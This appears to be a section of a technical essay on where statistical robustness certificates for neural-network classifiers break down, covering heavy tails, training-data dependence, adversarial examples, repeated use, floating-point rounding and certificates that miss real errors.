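So if we can bound L_G, we can certify a classifier for generated images without knowing their distribution. But the same theorem implies that a generator can't reproduce heavy tails. Tam and Dunson trained GANs and a diffusion model on 10,000 draws from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. The generated samples matched the centre well but contained no outliers. A GAN trained on 16 years of daily stock-index returns reproduced the correlation between two indices but missed the extreme days. A certificate based on such a generator would not cover the inputs most likely to cause trouble.

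### The inputs are independent of the weights

The tail bounds assume that the weights are fixed before the input is drawn. This is true of new inputs but not of training examples, which helped determine the weights. Yaakoubi and colleagues, for example, state their results only for a new input that is independent of the training data.

For example, suppose we set a single linear unit's weight vector to x₁/|x₁|, where x₁ is a training example. Its output on x₁ is |x₁|, or about 28, but the probability of an output that large on a new input is below 10⁻¹⁷⁰. With 100 training examples and random labels of +1 and −1, we could instead multiply each example by its label, add up the results, and use the sum, scaled to length 1, as the weight vector. The unit then gives the correct sign on about 99.7% of the training examples, with an average margin of 2.8 standard deviations, but on only half of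 new inputs.

The simplest fix is to hold some data out of training and use only those data to estimate the input distribution or the mean margin. A certificate for a photograph plus noise requires only that the noise be independent of the weights, so the photograph may come from the training set.

A guarantee for the training examples themselves requires a uniform bound, one that holds for all possible weights at once. For the linear unit, the largest output on x among weight vectors of length 1 is exactly |x|. At δ = 10⁻⁶, a band for one fixed weight vector extends 4.75 above the mean, but a band that covers every weight vector must extend at least 28. The bound on |x| shows that 33.3 is enough.

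For a larger network, the usual method is to choose a finite set of weight settings, called a net, so that every allowed setting is close to a point in the net, and then apply the union bound over those points. For a ball of radius 1 in p dimensions, a net with a point within ε of every setting may need (1 + 2/ε)^p points. For the 18,273 parameters of DeepGOF-1 and ε = 0.1, the logarithm of this number is about 55,600. If every network in the ball has Lipschitz constant at most L, the band widens from 5.26L to 334L, before any allowance for settings between the net's points.

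For the average output over 60,000 independent training examples, the band shrinks by a factor of √60,000, to 1.4L. Uniform bounds can therefore usefully constrain average performance on a training set, but they constrain the output on a single training example very little.

Using the same samples to choose a half-space and estimate its probability also increases the number of samples needed. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) do this in d dimensions in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓₚ-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*. For an accuracy of a, their guarantee needs about d ln(d)/a² samples, times an unspecified constant. With d = 784 and a = 0.01, this is 52 million times the constant. For a half-space chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality needs only about 18,000 samples for the same accuracy at 95% confidence.

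An ε-net can sometimes be made smaller by building it at a narrow layer of the network. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) uses this method to get bounds that hold for every input in a ball. The images of those inputs have the fewest dimensions at the narrow layers, so fewer points are needed to cover them.

### Nobody chooses the inputs

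Random inputs rarely fall in a failure set of probability 10⁻⁶, but almost all of them are close to it. By the isoperimetric theorem, the points within distance r of the set have probability at least Φ(−4.75 + r). For r = 7 this is Φ(2.25), or about 99%. A typical input has length 28, so someone who can change an input by a quarter of its length can make the network fail on almost every input.

Making δ smaller hardly helps, because reducing it from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² raises the upper limit on the median distance from a random input to the failure set only from 4.75 to 7.03. The nearest failure may be much closer.

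Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this argument to explain adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to make a classifier fail. If a linear classifier makes errors on 1% of noisy copies of an image, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 from the clean image. The same noise typically moves a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates, a distance of 5.5, more than 20 times as far.

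Neural networks aren't linear, but Ford and colleagues found errors at roughly the distances the linear formula predicts. In one ImageNet example, the network misclassified 0.1% of an image's noisy copies as a particular breed of dog when the noise had length about 31. The formula predicts such an error at distance 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. For noisy images, the isoperimetric theorem gives an upper limit on the median distance to the nearest error that holds for any classifier, and all five networks that Ford and colleagues tested were already close to it. Training on adversarial examples increased the distance mostly by lowering the error rate in noise.

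Bartlett and colleagues prove a related result for ReLU networks with random weights and a fixed number of layers. With high probability, changing an input by order 1/√d of its length is enough to reverse the sign of the output. Such a network is almost linear in a large region around the input, and its output is small compared with the product of the lengths of the gradient and the input.

Other theorems apply to natural images if the images meet certain conditions. Shafahi and colleagues assume that each class has a density of at most U on the unit cube and that the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to that class. A random image from the class is then either misclassified or within distance ε of a different decision, with probability at least

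1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

For U = 1 and ε = 1, this is 99.3% in any number of dimensions, although two random points in a 784-dimensional cube are typically about 11 apart.

Real images may not meet such conditions. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist when the data are concentrated on sets of very small volume. U is then huge, and the formula above gives no useful information. Prescott and colleagues measured concentration directly on CIFAR-10. They found a region that contains about 5% of the images, and only 6.3% are in it or can be moved into it when every pixel value may change by up to 8/255. The data therefore don't rule out a classifier with a 5% error rate that an adversary could raise only to 6.3%. On Gaussian data in 784 dimensions, the same method came within 0.1 percentage points of the exact answer.

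Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, estimated the volumes that image classes occupy at several resolutions. For vegetable-seed images at 32 × 32 pixels, the average class volume was about exp(−0.80 × 3,072). If U is the inverse of this volume, Shafahi and colleagues' bound is useful only for ε above about 28, which is half the cube's diagonal. At 96 × 96 pixels, the classes were even more concentrated.

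Yet the networks became easier to fool as the resolution rose. Fooling an adversarially trained network on 90% of the seed pictures took a mean squared change per pixel value of 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ at 64 × 64 pixels, but only 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ at 400 × 400. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

These replies don't help a certificate for Gaussian noise, because the isoperimetric theorem applies exactly to that noise. To allow for an adversary who can move each noisy input by a distance s, we must add Ls to the required mean margin. In the earlier digit example, L was 81 and the required mean margin was 4.26 for two classes. Protecting against changes of length 0.1 would raise it to 12.36.

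### The model runs only a few times

If we use the network k times with independent inputs, it fails at least once with probability up to 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ. For a million uses and δ = 10⁻⁶, this bound is 0.63.

The repair requires only a modestly wider band. By the union bound, the chance of any failure in k uses is at most kδ, whether or not the inputs are independent. Setting δ = 10⁻⁸ keeps this chance to at most 1% over a million uses and widens the Lipschitz band from 5.26L to 6.07L. For a billion uses, the band is 7.12L.

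Dependence between uses changes the pattern of failures but not their expected number. Suppose each reading from a sensor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, and the sensor's noise stays the same for 1,000 readings at a time. A million readings then contain only 1,000 independent draws, so the chance of any failure is about 0.1%. But any failure lasts for 1,000 readings, which may be worse than isolated errors for a system that averages its readings.

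Repetition also helps an attacker who can't control the noise. If each attempt gets new noise and the classifier fails with probability 10⁻⁶ each time, the attacker needs about a million attempts on average to cause a failure.

### The computer does exact arithmetic

The proofs treat weights and outputs as real numbers, but computers round them. The common 32-bit format (float32) keeps about seven significant digits. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for inputs where rounding matters and found some for which a verifier declared a network robust even though a permitted change altered its decision. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports an adversarial example within the certified radius of an unaltered test image.

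Rounding errors can produce false robustness certificates, even though Lipschitz bounds are usually so loose that one might expect them to absorb these errors. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier with a machine-checked proof of correctness in exact arithmetic. On ordinary trained networks, it issued false certificates only for input changes of length between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search among real test images found none at the standard radii.

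Murray then altered the weights to add 10⁶ to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtract its effect from the output. This makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic, but float32 numbers near 10⁶ are 1/16 apart, so rounding destroys much of the information in the features. The altered MNIST network was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently. On CIFAR-10 the same attack produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of those issued.

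Rounding makes the computed output jump, so no finite Lipschitz constant holds for the computed function, however large. Murray keeps the constant for exact arithmetic and proves a separate limit on the rounding error for every input within the certified radius. The margin must then exceed the Lipschitz term plus this limit. Running the network once more in 64-bit arithmetic gives measurements that tighten the limit while keeping it valid. The table gives the percentage of test inputs that each version certifies.

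| Data | Exact arithmetic assumed | With proved rounding limit | With measurements added |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |

The loss is small except on CIFAR-10, where the inputs have large norms compared with the certified radius. In 64-bit arithmetic, accounting for rounding removed no certificates on any of the networks.

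The program that calculates the certificate also makes rounding errors. To account for them, *Getting a-Round Guarantees* uses interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range that contains the exact value. Murray computes the norms of the weight matrices in 64-bit arithmetic with a proved limit on the error. This took 19.5 seconds for the CIFAR-10 network, compared with tens of hours using exact fractions. Most other verifiers, including the successors of CROWN, still assume exact arithmetic.

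The same repair works for Gaussian inputs. We choose a ball that contains the input with high probability, bound the rounding error inside it by D, and add D to the required mean margin. As with the other cut-offs, we count inputs outside the ball as failures.

### The band captures what matters

A network that ignores its input and always chooses the same class has a Lipschitz constant of zero. Its output never leaves its band, so we can certify it for any δ, but it is useless as a classifier. Certificates for real networks don't establish correctness either, because a positive margin shows only that the decision stays the same, and that decision may be wrong.

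Murray's results show how often this happens. On HIGGS, where the task is to separate the traces of a particle from background events, the exact-arithmetic check certified 82.88% of the test points, but only 62.69% were both certified and correctly classified. About a quarter of the certified points were therefore misclassified. The share was 22% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on MNIST.

The correct label can also change with the input. If the noise is strong enough to make a 3 look like an 8, a network that still outputs 3 has a positive margin but is wrong. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues distinguish a change in the network's prediction from a prediction that differs from the true class of the altered input. The two are nearly equivalent when the network is accurate and the changes are small, but Gaussian noise in many dimensions is often not small.

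A score can also miss the problem it is supposed to detect. DeepGOF-1's score depends only on the total residual in each cell of its map. Suppose the risk model overestimates the risk of death by ten percentage points for half the patients in every cell and underestimates it by the same amount for the other half. The errors cancel in every total, so no test based on the map can detect them reliably. Ebrahim and colleagues also calculated a set of patterns, which they call the blind cone, that appear on the map but don't raise the network's score, however strong they are.

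For a classifier, we can bound the error rate on noisy inputs by adding two probabilities. If the noise doesn't change the true class, the network is wrong on a noisy input only if it was wrong on the clean one or the noise changed its decision. The error rate is therefore at most the clean error rate plus the average failure probability of the certificates. A tail bound can show that the second term is as small as 10⁻⁹, but the first has to be estimated from labelled examples. After 10,000 labelled examples without a mistake, the 3/N rule still only bounds the clean error rate by 0.0003.
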